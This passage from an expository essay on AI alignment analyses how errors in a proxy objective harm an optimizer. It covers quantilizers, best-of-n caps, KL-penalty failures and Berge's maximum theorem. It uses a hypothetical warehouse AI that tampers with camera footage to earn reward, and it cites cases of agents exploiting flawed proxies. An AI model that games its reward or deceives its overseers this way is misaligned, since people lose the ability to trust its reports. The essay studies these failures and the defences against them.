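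Larger cells would lower the bound if they were easier to reach, but the paper argues that they may not be. It considers an environment without chance, in which each policy leads to one outcome, and assumes that all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. In the extreme version of this assumption, the AI can reach either all the outcomes in a cell or none of them. The cell is then exactly as hard to reach as a single outcome, so the bound does not fall.

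That conclusion depends heavily on the extreme assumption. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/1,000. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the cell's attainability is also 1/1,000, and the bound remains 2,330 bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the bound drops to under 4 bits. The paper's assumption that similar outcomes are similarly attainable is reasonable, but the true figure could lie almost anywhere between these extremes.

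Theorem 2 therefore solves only part of the problem. It allows for similarity within a cell but not between cells, so two nearly identical outcomes on either side of a boundary can have unrelated values. Describing the hill would still take a long list of separate facts, one for each cell. The paper leaves richer forms of generalization to future work. So far, the theorems show that a safe objective takes a lot of information to specify if human values are a collection of unrelated judgments. They don't establish that human values are like that, and people's ability to judge many new situations from familiar ones is some evidence against it.

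Both theorems are consistent with the continuity argument's claim about choice, because a proxy uniformly close enough to the true utility would still be safe under the paper's assumptions. But when every cell's value is a separate fact, such a proxy would have to contain at least as much information as the bound requires. The result is therefore mainly about learning, the link from training data to an objective. In Grace's terms, it gives a possible reason d might stay large even after a lot of training.

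### Later corrections and weaker optimization

The bound also depends on the objective being fixed before the AI learns about its environment. If people could wait to see which of the 1,000 groups was reachable and then supply information about that group alone, they would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2,330. Marklund and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the AI keeps learning what people want while it acts and asks them about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe. The approach would work poorly in the warehouse example, because people who looked at the tampered footage would approve of the theft.

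The theorems also assume an AI that fully optimizes its proxy. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimize an objective while people use it, and the paper leaves open when it would be safe.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for an AI that optimizes less strongly. The AI starts from the best policies that anyone could choose without information, and a penalty limits how far it moves from them. This is the same kind of rule as at the railway junction. If the designers can provide any information at all, some combination of proxy and optimization strength gives an expected true utility above the contemporary value. The main condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true utility, so that choosing among them can bring a gain.

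When optimization is weak, the change in expected true utility is roughly proportional to the covariance between proxy and true utility across the starting options. A proxy that tends to give better options higher scores therefore improves the result at first, even if it is badly wrong about a few of them. At the junction, this covariance is positive for the blurred proxy and slightly negative for the spiked one, so only the spiked proxy did harm from the start. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a helpful proxy exists, but not that training will find one or that the improvement will be large.

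## The case that limited optimization keeps small errors small

Goldilocks' Law supports a third position, that the harm from a flawed objective depends on how hard a system pursues it. People who take this position can accept that fully optimizing a slightly wrong objective would be disastrous, but they doubt that capable systems have to optimize that hard, or they look for ways to keep them from doing so.

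### Whether capable agents optimize to extremes

Value fragility threatens the actual future only if advanced agents optimize intensely, and Carlsmith treats the claim that they will as a separate empirical one. Its supporters usually think that intensity comes with capability, so a superintelligence with any goals at all would push them to extremes. Carlsmith suspects that desires can vary in other ways. For example, an AI might care about how it acts as well as about what results, or it might not care about the distant future. He doesn't think the standard arguments justify high confidence that nearly all sophisticated agents would fit the usual picture of an agent that maximizes a utility function.

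An AI might also gain less and less from additional resources. Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of its possible utility from a very small amount of resources and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%. If people let it keep the small amount, it would have little to gain from a risky takeover.

He also asks whether anyone should want milder optimization, since a less optimized future sounds worse. Such a future is worse by the objective being optimized, but if that objective is a flawed proxy, the future can be better by the true utility, as with the blurred proxy at the railway junction.

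Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether agents maximize their values at all. In his account, a value is a collection of influences on decisions, each active in some situations. Someone who values candy may grab it on sight, plan a trip to get some when hungry, and salivate at the word, but they would still value candy if they didn't salivate. The person's mind doesn't score every conceivable plan for candy, so there is no score for a search to exploit.

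Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever their mother would evaluate as working hard with a child who wants to work hard. The first child benefits from any plan that fools the mother, so her evaluation has to be right about every plan the child can imagine. The second child has no reason to look for plans that fool their own judgment, because fooling themselves wouldn't get any work done. Turner expects capable agents that can think about their own thinking to avoid self-deception for the same reason. They would still make ordinary mistakes. A person who is grumpy while considering one of three research projects may wrongly reject it, but if all three are sensible, the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous.

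This argument covers only mistakes that the agent itself would recognize as mistakes. If the AI guarding the warehouse values the safety of the goods, tampering with the cameras would defeat its purpose. But if training has instead led it to value full shelves on the footage, tampering would serve that value, and reflection would give it no reason to stop. Turner accepts that a superintelligence that cared only about something like paperclips and optimized the whole future for them would kill everyone. His argument implies that an agent's values can be less precise, but they still have to be roughly right.

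To be useful, such an agent has to find plans much better than the first ones it considers, and a process that finds unusually good plans might also find unusually misleading ones. Turner has written only preliminary pseudocode for the kind of agent he describes, so it is hard to say how far it could search safely.

### A cap on how likely any option becomes

For one kind of limit, the question of how far a search can safely go has a simple mathematical answer. Let P be the *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option without selection by the proxy. It might describe the outputs of a language model before further training, or the actions of a person doing the same task. Let Q be the distribution after selection, and suppose that selection makes no option more than C times as likely as before:

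Q(x) ≤ C × P(x) for every option x.

Write e(x) for the gap between the proxy and the true utility on option x, counted as positive in either direction. Then

expected error after selection = Σ Q(x)e(x) ≤ Σ C × P(x)e(x) = C × average error.

If the average error under the base distribution is 0.0001 and C is 100, the expected error after selection is at most 0.01. Selection is also sure to raise expected true utility if it raises the expected proxy score by more than (C + 1) times the average error, or 0.0101 in this example. The extra 1 accounts for the proxy's error on the base distribution.

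The same reasoning works for any quantity that is never negative. Setting e(x) to 1 for catastrophic options and 0 for all others shows that selection multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by at most C, however high the proxy scores those options.

Full optimization satisfies the condition only with a C too large to be useful. If the highest-scoring option has a base probability of one in a billion, choosing it every time requires a C of a billion. This is why the warehouse AI could lose 0.95 even though its reward model had an average error of one in a million. Weaker optimization allows a smaller C. For example, when scores lie between 0 and 1, the exponential rule from the junction has a C of at most e^k, or about 148 at k = 5.

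### One overscored option in a million

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better outputs from a language model. The model produces n independent outputs, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An output can't be picked unless it appears among the n, and an output with base probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n × p. Best-of-n therefore makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so C = n.

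Suppose one option has a base probability of one in a million, a true utility of 0 and a proxy score of 1. The proxy scores everything else correctly, and the true utilities of the other options range evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy's average error is one in a million. Whenever the overscored option appears among the n samples, it is selected.

| Number of samples (n) | Chance that the bad option appears | Cap on expected error | Expected true utility |
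|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 | 0.00005 |

Every row uses the same reward model, which is nearly harmless at n = 1,000 but ruins almost every result at n = 10,000,000. The cap equals the whole range of the scale at n = 1,000,000, so it is uninformative from that point on.

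Expected true utility peaks near n = 1,000. Missing the best outputs lowers it by about 1/n, and the bad option lowers it by about n/1,000,000. The first loss is larger below 1,000 samples, and the second is larger above. If the bad option were a hundred times rarer, the best n would be only ten times larger.

Developers can estimate how rare bad outputs are by checking random outputs from the base distribution. If they check three million and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Best-of-1,000 sampling would then include a bad output at most about 0.1% of the time. The same test provides almost no reassurance about best-of-ten-million. The test also depends on the checkers recognizing bad outputs, which people who saw only the warehouse footage could not do.

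### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, which has the cap built in. It ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together have a fraction q of the base probability, and picks from these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. Each option it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so C = 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, an agent that picks from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of one that picks from the base distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

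No other rule with the same cap achieves a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring option all the probability the cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one.

The spiked proxy from the railway junction, which ranks the crash first, shows how much a quantilizer's results depend on the base distribution. If all four settings start out equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks either the crash or the best setting, for an expected true utility of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 from random choice. The base distribution could instead describe a human signaller who sends both trains straight 70% of the time, turns only train 2 about 20% of the time, turns only train 1 about 10% of the time, and causes a crash once in a million. This signaller's expected true utility is 0.81, and a quantilizer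 with q = 0.5 raises it to almost exactly 0.9, the best possible. The quantilizer's chance of a crash is two in a million, whereas full optimization of the same proxy would crash the trains every time.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related result for an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent first explores every state, then settles in a random state whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 100 states pass because their true rewards exceed the threshold and five others pass only because of false rewards, the agent has about a 5% chance of settling in a bad state. Its average loss over time is close to zero when only a small fraction of states have false rewards.

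Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that it isn't enough in general to assume only that the proxy's errors average out to nearly zero. Large overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average, yet the top-scoring options may contain only the overestimates. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, plain imitation of the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. The cap on expected error counts every error as positive, so errors can't cancel.

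Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with proxies that could be exploited. One proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right when its real task was to reach the finish line quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third rewarded a pinball player for its score even if it trapped the ball in one spot. Systems trained to maximize these proxies exploited all three and did badly on the true measure.

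Quantilizers, which imitated only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy, did better than the maximizers in every environment. On the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations also worked substantially better than imitating all of them. On the other two tasks it worked somewhat worse, so the protection there came from copying people.

Training a more general quantilizer may be difficult. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

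### Limits that come from training itself

Ordinary training may also protect against reward errors on rare outputs, even without a cap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies policy gradient, the main family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. These methods make an output more likely if its reward is above the current average. An output's own effect on training is proportional to its probability, so an output the model almost never produces has almost no effect, even when its reward is badly wrong.

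Their Proposition 2 compares two training runs from the same starting point, one on the proxy and one on the true reward. Suppose the two rewards differ only on a certain set of outputs. At every moment up to time T, the two trained models will give any group of outputs probabilities within ε of each other, provided that

initial probability of the wrongly scored outputs ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error on those outputs. The model represents each output as a list of numbers called a feature vector, and B is the size of the largest such vector. T is roughly the number of training steps times the step size.

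For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, Δ can be as large as 2. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the wrongly scored outputs can then have a total initial probability of at most about 4.5 in ten million at T = 1, so a single wrongly scored output that starts at one in a million exceeds the limit. At T = 2, the limit is about two in a hundred billion. This limit shrinks exponentially with training time.

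Going over the limit doesn't mean that training will go wrong, because the proposition gives only a sufficient condition, and the real tolerance may be far larger. If outputs share no features and a one-in-a-million output beats the average reward by 1, the quantity that sets its probability rises by only a millionth per unit of time. With everything else fixed, the output would stay rare for hundreds of thousands of units. It can become common much sooner if it resembles outputs that training is making more likely, because training raises the probabilities of similar outputs together. For example, a false report that the goods are safe may share nearly all its features with a true one.

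Shang and colleagues analyze a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, though their experiments suggest that the insights carry over to practice. They also find that some reward errors help. Policy gradient can get stuck on a mediocre output that the model already produces often, and giving that output too low a reward can speed up progress towards better ones. So the harm an error does under limited training depends on where training starts as well as on the error's size.

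### What a limit gives up

A cap limits success in the same way it limits failure. Suppose the base distribution accomplishes some task once in a trillion attempts. A system that succeeds half the time needs a cap C of at least 500 billion, which also allows similarly rare harmful shortcuts to become common. Limited optimization is therefore most useful when ordinary behaviour already includes good solutions. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to want AI systems for much harder tasks.

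Developers could switch to a base distribution that is better at the task, for example by training a model on its own best outputs and then sampling from the new model. But the caps multiply, so after two rounds with C = 1,000, an option can be a million times as likely as it was originally.

When good solutions are easy to find, limiting optimization may sacrifice little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers outputs whose true reward follows a normal distribution. Even if one could always identify the best of N samples, its expected reward would be at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. This ceiling rises by about 40%, from 3.7 to 5.3, when N goes from a thousand to a million, while the cap on expected error rises a thousandfold.

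Limiting optimization gives up more value if a few options are vastly better than the rest. Suppose the chance that an option's value exceeds v falls as 1/v². The value of the best of N samples then grows roughly as √N, so taking a thousand times as many samples makes it about 32 times as high. Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of a happy world with a galaxy-filling civilization suggests that long-run value could be spread this unevenly. If it is, a strict limit might prevent catastrophe but still give up most of the value that could have been achieved.

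Competition could push developers to loosen their limits even when those limits reduce performance only slightly. As long as more optimization makes a product better, a company that holds back loses customers to one that doesn't. Past the peak in the best-of-n table, though, more optimization makes the product worse, and researchers have observed similar peaks in trained language models. A company that can see the decline has a selfish reason to stop. This incentive is weak when the company mistakes failure for success or when the damage falls on outsiders. And if one unrestrained system could do irreversible harm, limiting the others would offer little protection.

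The cap also applies to each decision separately. At n = 1,000, the example's bad option is chosen about once in a thousand uses, or about a thousand times in a million uses. That may be acceptable if each failure is a bad essay, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic. When decisions form a sequence, the caps multiply, so ten choices with C = 10 can make a whole plan ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the cap to complete plans instead would leave much less room to improve each choice.

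### When a penalty on divergence fails

The penalty that developers commonly use to keep a language model close to its base model is a different kind of limit. It applies to the *KL divergence*, the Kullback–Leibler measure from Marklund and colleagues' bound, extended here to all possible outputs:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)).

The formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed and averages this over the outputs that the trained model produces. If no output becomes more than C times as likely, the KL divergence is at most log C. But a small KL divergence doesn't imply a small C. If training raises one output's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the output becomes a billion times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02 (using natural logarithms).

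*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this gap can make the penalty ineffective. The paper treats the proxy as the true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the base model's probability of a proxy score above t falls as 1/t³, and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the expected proxy score. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is about 0.0003 when t is a million and about 0.0000004 when t is a billion, because the policy behaves like the base model almost all the time and only occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the expected score as high as one likes, and the KL divergence still stays near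 zero if t is large enough. If the extreme scores are due to error, expected true utility stays about where it started. If the probability of a score above t instead fell as e^(−t), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 however large t was.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that optimizing the measure can be counterproductive when the tail is long.

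Kwa and colleagues note that their result proves only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched one of the models for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best they found would have been a poor exploit, because using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the expected reward by only about 0.02.

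A bounded reward prevents the failure entirely. If proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty follows the exponential rule from the junction, with k equal to one divided by the penalty's weight, which restores the finite cap of e^k. But bounding the reward can introduce its own error. If a stock-trading system's recorded profits and losses stop at some limit, a ruinous loss can score the same as a large one.

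Light-tailed errors also don't guarantee good outcomes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected true utility without limit. They think real reward models violate the independence condition, and they give an example where this matters. True utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except on outputs with true utility between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so extreme selection does no better than no selection.

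Capping every output's probability blocks the heavy-tailed exploit, because an output that the base model produces once in a trillion times can't become common under a modest C, however high its score. But the cap doesn't ensure that selection remains useful. Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true utility returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. The "catastrophe" in their title is this loss of all benefit from optimizing, which is much milder than the catastrophes that Yudkowsky and Grace discuss.

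## When the best choice is stable under a changed objective

A cap on optimization can limit the harm from a flawed proxy even if the proxy is badly wrong about a few options. A system that optimizes without a cap needs a sufficiently accurate proxy, and mathematicians have worked out how accurate it must be for several kinds of problem. The simplest result applies to any choice set.

### Twice the largest error

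Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true utility on every option the optimizer can reach, so the uniform error is at most ε. Let x* be the best option by the true utility and x′ the option that scores highest on the proxy. Three inequalities then limit the loss:

1. U(x*) ≤ U′(x*) + ε, because the proxy is within ε of the true utility at x*.
2. U′(x*) ≤ U′(x′), because x′ has the highest proxy score.
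3. U′(x′) ≤ U(x′) + ε, because the proxy is also within ε at x′.

Together they give U(x*) ≤ U(x′) + 2ε, so the loss is at most 2ε.

Real optimizers rarely find the exact maximum. If the selected option's proxy score is within η of the maximum, the second line becomes U′(x*) ≤ U′(x′) + η, and the loss is at most 2ε + η. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.03, the loss is at most 0.13.

At the railway junction, the blurred proxy has a uniform error of 0.12, so the bound is 0.24, and the actual loss is 0.2. The loss can equal the bound of 2ε. If two options are worth 0.2 and 0 and the proxy scores both at 0.1, then ε is 0.1, and an optimizer that breaks the tie by choosing the worse option loses 0.2, which is 2ε.

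The proof uses the proxy's error at only two options, the best one and the selected one. The loss equals how much too low the proxy scores the best option, plus how much too high it scores the selected one, minus the gap between their proxy scores. For the blurred proxy this is 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.20. An error shared by all options does no harm, since a proxy that scores everything 0.3 too high still ranks the options correctly. The loss is therefore never more than the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest errors, with errors counted as negative when the score is too low.

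If "error" means uniform error, this proves Grace's premise that some error above zero is tolerable. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best available future is worth 1, a uniform error of 0.05 guarantees at least 90% of the best available value, and a uniform error of 0.25 guarantees at least half. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same percentages, 90% for a near-best future and 50% for a mostly great one, but they compare with the best feasible future.

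The condition covers every option within reach, including those nobody has thought of, so keeping the error within 5% or 25% is harder than it may sound. Tampering alone makes the warehouse reward model fail this condition. When the options are long plans, ε has to cover the error in the value of a whole plan, and small errors at each step may add up.

### Berge's maximum theorem

The 2ε bound starts from a known error. A theorem that the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959 instead covers a family of objectives, such as proxies that come closer and closer to the true utility. Economists use the theorem to study how a consumer's best purchases respond to prices and income.

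Let θ be a parameter that picks out one objective from the family, let f(x, θ) be the score of option x under that objective, and let C(θ) be the choice set. Setting θ to 0 gives the true utility, so f(x, 0) = U(x). In the modern form that *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives, the theorem has three conditions:

- The score is *jointly continuous*. If the options x₁, x₂, … approach x while the parameters θ₁, θ₂, … approach θ, then the scores f(xₙ, θₙ) approach f(x, θ).
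- Each choice set is nonempty and *compact*. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, this means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a compact set. The numbers strictly below 1 don't, and an optimizer that wanted the largest of them would never find it.
- The choice set changes continuously with θ. This combines two properties. *Upper hemicontinuity* means that a small enough change in θ adds no options far from the existing ones. *Lower hemicontinuity* means that a small enough change leaves every existing option with a close neighbour in the new set.

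Under these conditions, the highest achievable score, M(θ), changes continuously with θ. The set of optimal options (the argmax) is nonempty and compact. It is also upper hemicontinuous, which means that after a small enough change in θ, every optimal option is close to one that was optimal before.

The third condition holds automatically when the choice set is the same for every objective in the family, as when comparing a proxy with the true utility. It could fail if θ also described what a system can do. For example, repairing the stuck switch at the junction adds two settings at once. The first two conditions are easy to meet when there are finitely many options, such as all texts up to some fixed length, because every finite set is compact and the score only has to vary continuously with θ.

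The proof is short when the choice set is a fixed compact set K. Let θ₁, θ₂, … approach θ, and let xₙ be an optimal option for θₙ.

1. Because K is compact, some subsequence of the options x₁, x₂, … converges to an option x in K.
2. For any other option y in K, f(xₙ, θₙ) ≥ f(y, θₙ), because xₙ is optimal for θₙ.
3. By joint continuity, both sides approach their limits along the subsequence, so f(x, θ) ≥ f(y, θ). Since y could be any option, x is optimal for θ.

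The limit of optimal options is therefore optimal, so the argmax is upper hemicontinuous when the set of options is compact. Along the same subsequence, the highest score M(θₙ) = f(xₙ, θₙ) approaches f(x, θ) = M(θ). The whole sequence of highest scores also converges to M(θ). If infinitely many terms stayed away from M(θ), their options would have a convergent subsequence, and by the same argument the scores along it would approach M(θ), which is a contradiction.

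If the choice set varies, upper hemicontinuity ensures that the limit x belongs to C(θ). Lower hemicontinuity guarantees that some options yₙ in C(θₙ) approach y, and the second step uses them in place of y.

### From the proxy's score to the true loss

Berge's conclusion about M(θ) concerns f(xₙ, θₙ), the proxy's score for the option that maximizes it, whereas the dispute about AI values concerns that option's true utility, f(xₙ, 0).

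The missing step is that the true loss from optimizing a slightly perturbed objective tends to zero as the perturbation does. This follows from the proof. Suppose a sequence of proxies approaches the true utility, so that θₙ approaches 0, but the loss stays above some fixed amount for infinitely many of them. The options that those proxies select have a subsequence that converges to some x, and x is optimal for the true utility. Because the true utility is continuous, the true utilities of the options along this subsequence approach U(x), the best possible value, so their losses approach zero, which contradicts the assumption.

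For a fixed choice set, the 2ε bound gives the same result, because joint continuity on a compact set makes the uniform error go to zero as θ approaches 0. Otherwise, some sequence of options would have errors above a fixed size as θ approached 0, and f would be discontinuous at the limit of one of its subsequences. So in this setting, we can use Berge's conditions to recognize families of proxies whose uniform error vanishes.

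Joint continuity requires more than a proxy that becomes accurate for each option, or accurate on average. Let the true utility be 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and let the proxy add a spike of height 2 and width θ, centred at 1 − θ. As θ shrinks, the spike narrows and moves toward x = 1, so the proxy's score for any fixed option is exactly right once θ is small enough. The average error over the interval also tends to zero. But the optimizer always selects the top of the spike, which is close to x = 1 when θ is small, so the loss in true utility approaches 1.

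In *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026) study problems in which both the objective and the choice set are approximations, for example because of forecasting errors or rounding. One condition they use, *continuous convergence*, requires that whenever options xₙ approach x, the score of xₙ under the nth proxy approaches U(x). The moving spike violates this condition because the tops of the spikes approach x = 1, where the true utility is 0, but their scores approach 2.

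*Hypo-convergence* is a weaker condition than uniform convergence and treats overscoring and underscoring differently. Along a sequence of proxies, the scores of options approaching x can't settle above U(x), but only one sequence of options approaching x needs to have scores that approach U(x). This allows narrow dips but not narrow spikes. For example, if the true objective is 1 − x, the best option is x = 0. If the proxy has a dip of depth 1 there that disappears by x = θ, the optimizer picks x = θ and loses only θ. As θ shrinks, the loss approaches zero even though the uniform error stays at 1. Underscoring the best option does little harm if a similar option can take its place, whereas the optimizer may choose a bad option because it is overscored.

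Berge's theorem also gives no rate at which the loss falls. Let the true utility be −x for x between 0 and 1, and let the proxy be −|x − g|, where g = 1/ln(1/θ). This family meets all the theorem's conditions, and the loss is g. Shrinking θ from 0.001 to 0.000001 only halves the loss, from about 0.145 to about 0.072.

For reward models, θ might be the distance between a network's weights and some ideal setting. A standard neural network's scores vary continuously with both its weights and its input. If some setting of the weights reproduced the true utility exactly on a compact set of inputs, every setting close enough to it would lead to only a small loss. But the theorem doesn't show that training will get that close, and no ideal setting exists for the warehouse model, which receives only the footage.

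### Large changes in the choice

The agent that went to the wrong end of a line lost very little, and the same can happen when a choice has two parts. Suppose a planner divides a budget of 1 between two projects, spending a on the first and b on the second. The possible plans form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A plan is worth a + tb, where t is the value of a unit spent on the second project relative to a unit spent on the first.

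The best plan spends everything on the first project if t is below 1, for a value of 1, and everything on the second if t is above 1, for a value of t. The highest achievable value changes continuously with t, but the best plan switches abruptly from one project to the other when t passes 1. If t is 0.98 in the true objective but 1.02 in the proxy, the planner spends the entire budget on the wrong project and loses 0.02. The proxy's errors range from 0 to 0.04 across plans, so the general bound on the loss is 0.04.

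At t = 1, every plan that spends the whole budget is equally good, so the argmax is the entire edge between the two corners. This is consistent with upper hemicontinuity, the only kind Berge's theorem guarantees, because the best plans for nearby values of t are corners of that edge. Lower hemicontinuity fails because an even split is optimal at t = 1, but no plan near it is optimal once t changes.

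Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) study such jumps in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, for problems like sizing solar panels and batteries when prices are uncertain. In one example, a decision variable drops from 3 to 0 when a parameter moves from −7.1 to −7, while the lowest achievable value of the objective changes by only 0.1. Several solutions are optimal at −7, and the 0 comes from choosing the one with the smallest value of the variable.

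Accepting any option whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the best removes this kind of jump. The set of acceptable options then provably changes continuously with the coefficients of the objective, however small the tolerance. In the budget example with a tolerance of 0.01, the smallest acceptable spending on the first project falls smoothly from 0.5 at t = 0.98 to zero at t = 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the same fall happens between t = 0.9998 and t = 0.9999. The change can therefore be extremely steep, and a system could still move abruptly from one acceptable option to another.

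Istace and colleagues find that a tolerance isn't enough when the uncertainty affects the coefficients of the constraints. For example, a number x between 0 and 1 might have to satisfy θx ≤ 0. At θ = 0 every x is allowed, but at any θ above zero only x = 0 is. Berge's third condition rules out this sudden shrinking of the choice set.

These results apply only to the utility that the proxy approximates, and other quantities that people care about can still jump. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) gives an example in which a leader sets a number x, and a follower responds with the y between 0 and 1 that maximizes xy. The leader wants to minimize |x| + y. If x is slightly below zero, the follower picks y = 0, and the leader's total is close to 0. If x is slightly above zero, the follower picks y = 1, and the total is slightly more than 1. The two responses have almost the same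 value under the follower's objective.

At x = 0 the follower is indifferent, so the leader's cost could be anything from 0 to 1. A leader who expects the worst response has no best setting, because the cost keeps falling as x rises towards zero, but at zero the worst case becomes 1. If the follower were an AI and the leader its developer, treating xy as the true utility would imply almost no loss on either side of zero. The developer would disagree, because xy leaves out something the developer cares about.

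### A single smooth peak

In favourable cases, the loss shrinks much faster than the error. Suppose the true utility is smooth and *m-strongly concave*, which means that it curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(m/2)x². For any two options x and y,

U(y) ≤ U(x) + ∇U(x)·(y − x) − (m/2)|y − x|²,

where ∇U is the gradient, the direction and steepness of the utility's slope. Write the proxy as the true utility plus an error, and suppose that the error's gradient is never steeper than δ.

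If the proxy's best option x′ lies in the interior of the choice set, the proxy's gradient there is zero. The true utility's gradient at x′ must then exactly cancel the error's gradient, so it is no steeper than δ. Let r be the distance between x′ and the true optimum x*. Putting both options into the inequality gives

loss = U(x*) − U(x′) ≤ δr − (m/2)r².

The right-hand side is largest when r = δ/m, where it equals δ²/2m, so the loss is at most δ²/2m. If the true optimum is also in the interior, the selected option can't be further than δ/m from it, so neither the choice nor the loss jumps.

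The earlier example with true utility −(x − 3)² and a proxy that peaks at 3.1 meets these conditions. The curvature m is 2, and the error has a constant slope of 0.2. The bound is 0.2²/4 = 0.01, which is exactly the loss. The 2ε bound is much looser. If x can be anywhere between 0 and 10, the errors range from −0.61 to 1.39, so even after subtracting the shared part, ε is 1 and the bound is 2.

When the error is small but steep, the 2ε bound is tighter instead. An error of 0.001 × sin(1000x) has a slope of up to 1, so the curvature bound for the same hill is 0.25, while the 2ε bound is 0.002. Both bounds hold, so one can use the smaller.

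The curvature result depends on strong concavity, which rules out a second peak. Suppose the true utility has one peak of height 1 and another of height 0.95, ten units away. An error that rises steadily by 0.06 from the higher peak to the lower one has a slope of only 0.006, but it makes the lower peak look better, for a loss of 0.05. The curvature formula, with m = 2, would wrongly limit the loss to 0.000009. The 2ε bound still holds, and it limits the loss to 0.06 because the error varies by only that much. The curvature result is therefore relevant to AI values only if good futures lie around a single peak, or if the proxy already selects the right peak.

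Strong concavity is also hard to maintain over a large choice set. Suppose the options range from 0 to R, the true utility stays between 0 and 1, and its peak is in the middle. The utility can fall by at most 1 between the peak and the edge, so m can't exceed 8/R². The bound δ²/2m is then at least δ²R²/16. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the error's slope can be at most 0.04 when R is 10 and 0.0004 when R is 1,000.

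### A choice set without limits

Compactness keeps the selected options from growing without bound. Let the true utility be e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, which is highest at x = 0, where it equals 1, and approaches zero as x grows. Let the proxy be e^(−x) + θx, where θ is small and positive.

For any fixed x, the proxy's error is θx, which tends to zero as θ does. The score is jointly continuous in x and θ, and the choice set never changes. The optimizer loses no true utility when θ = 0. But for any θ above zero, even one in a billion, the proxy score grows without limit as x increases, so the optimizer keeps raising x and the true utility approaches zero.

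A smaller error can make the result worse if the system stops once it reaches a target score. To reach a score of 2, x must be about 20 when θ = 0.1 and about 200 when θ = 0.01. The true utility is about 0.000000002 in the first case and far smaller in the second.

Berge's theorem applies again if x can't exceed some limit R. The proxy's graph curves upward, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The score is 1 at x = 0 and e^(−R) + θR at x = R. The optimizer switches from the best option to the worst when

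θ = (1 − e^(−R))/R,

which is close to 1/R once R is more than a few units.

| Largest reachable x (R) | θ at which the choice switches | Loss just above the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Almost exactly 1 |

This agrees with the 2ε bound. The errors range from 0 at x = 0 to θR at x = R, so the loss can be at most θR. At the switch, the loss is 1 − e^(−R), which equals θR, so the bound is exact. Below the switch, the bound is loose. When θR = 0.5, for example, the bound is 0.5, but the optimizer still picks the best option, so the loss is 0.

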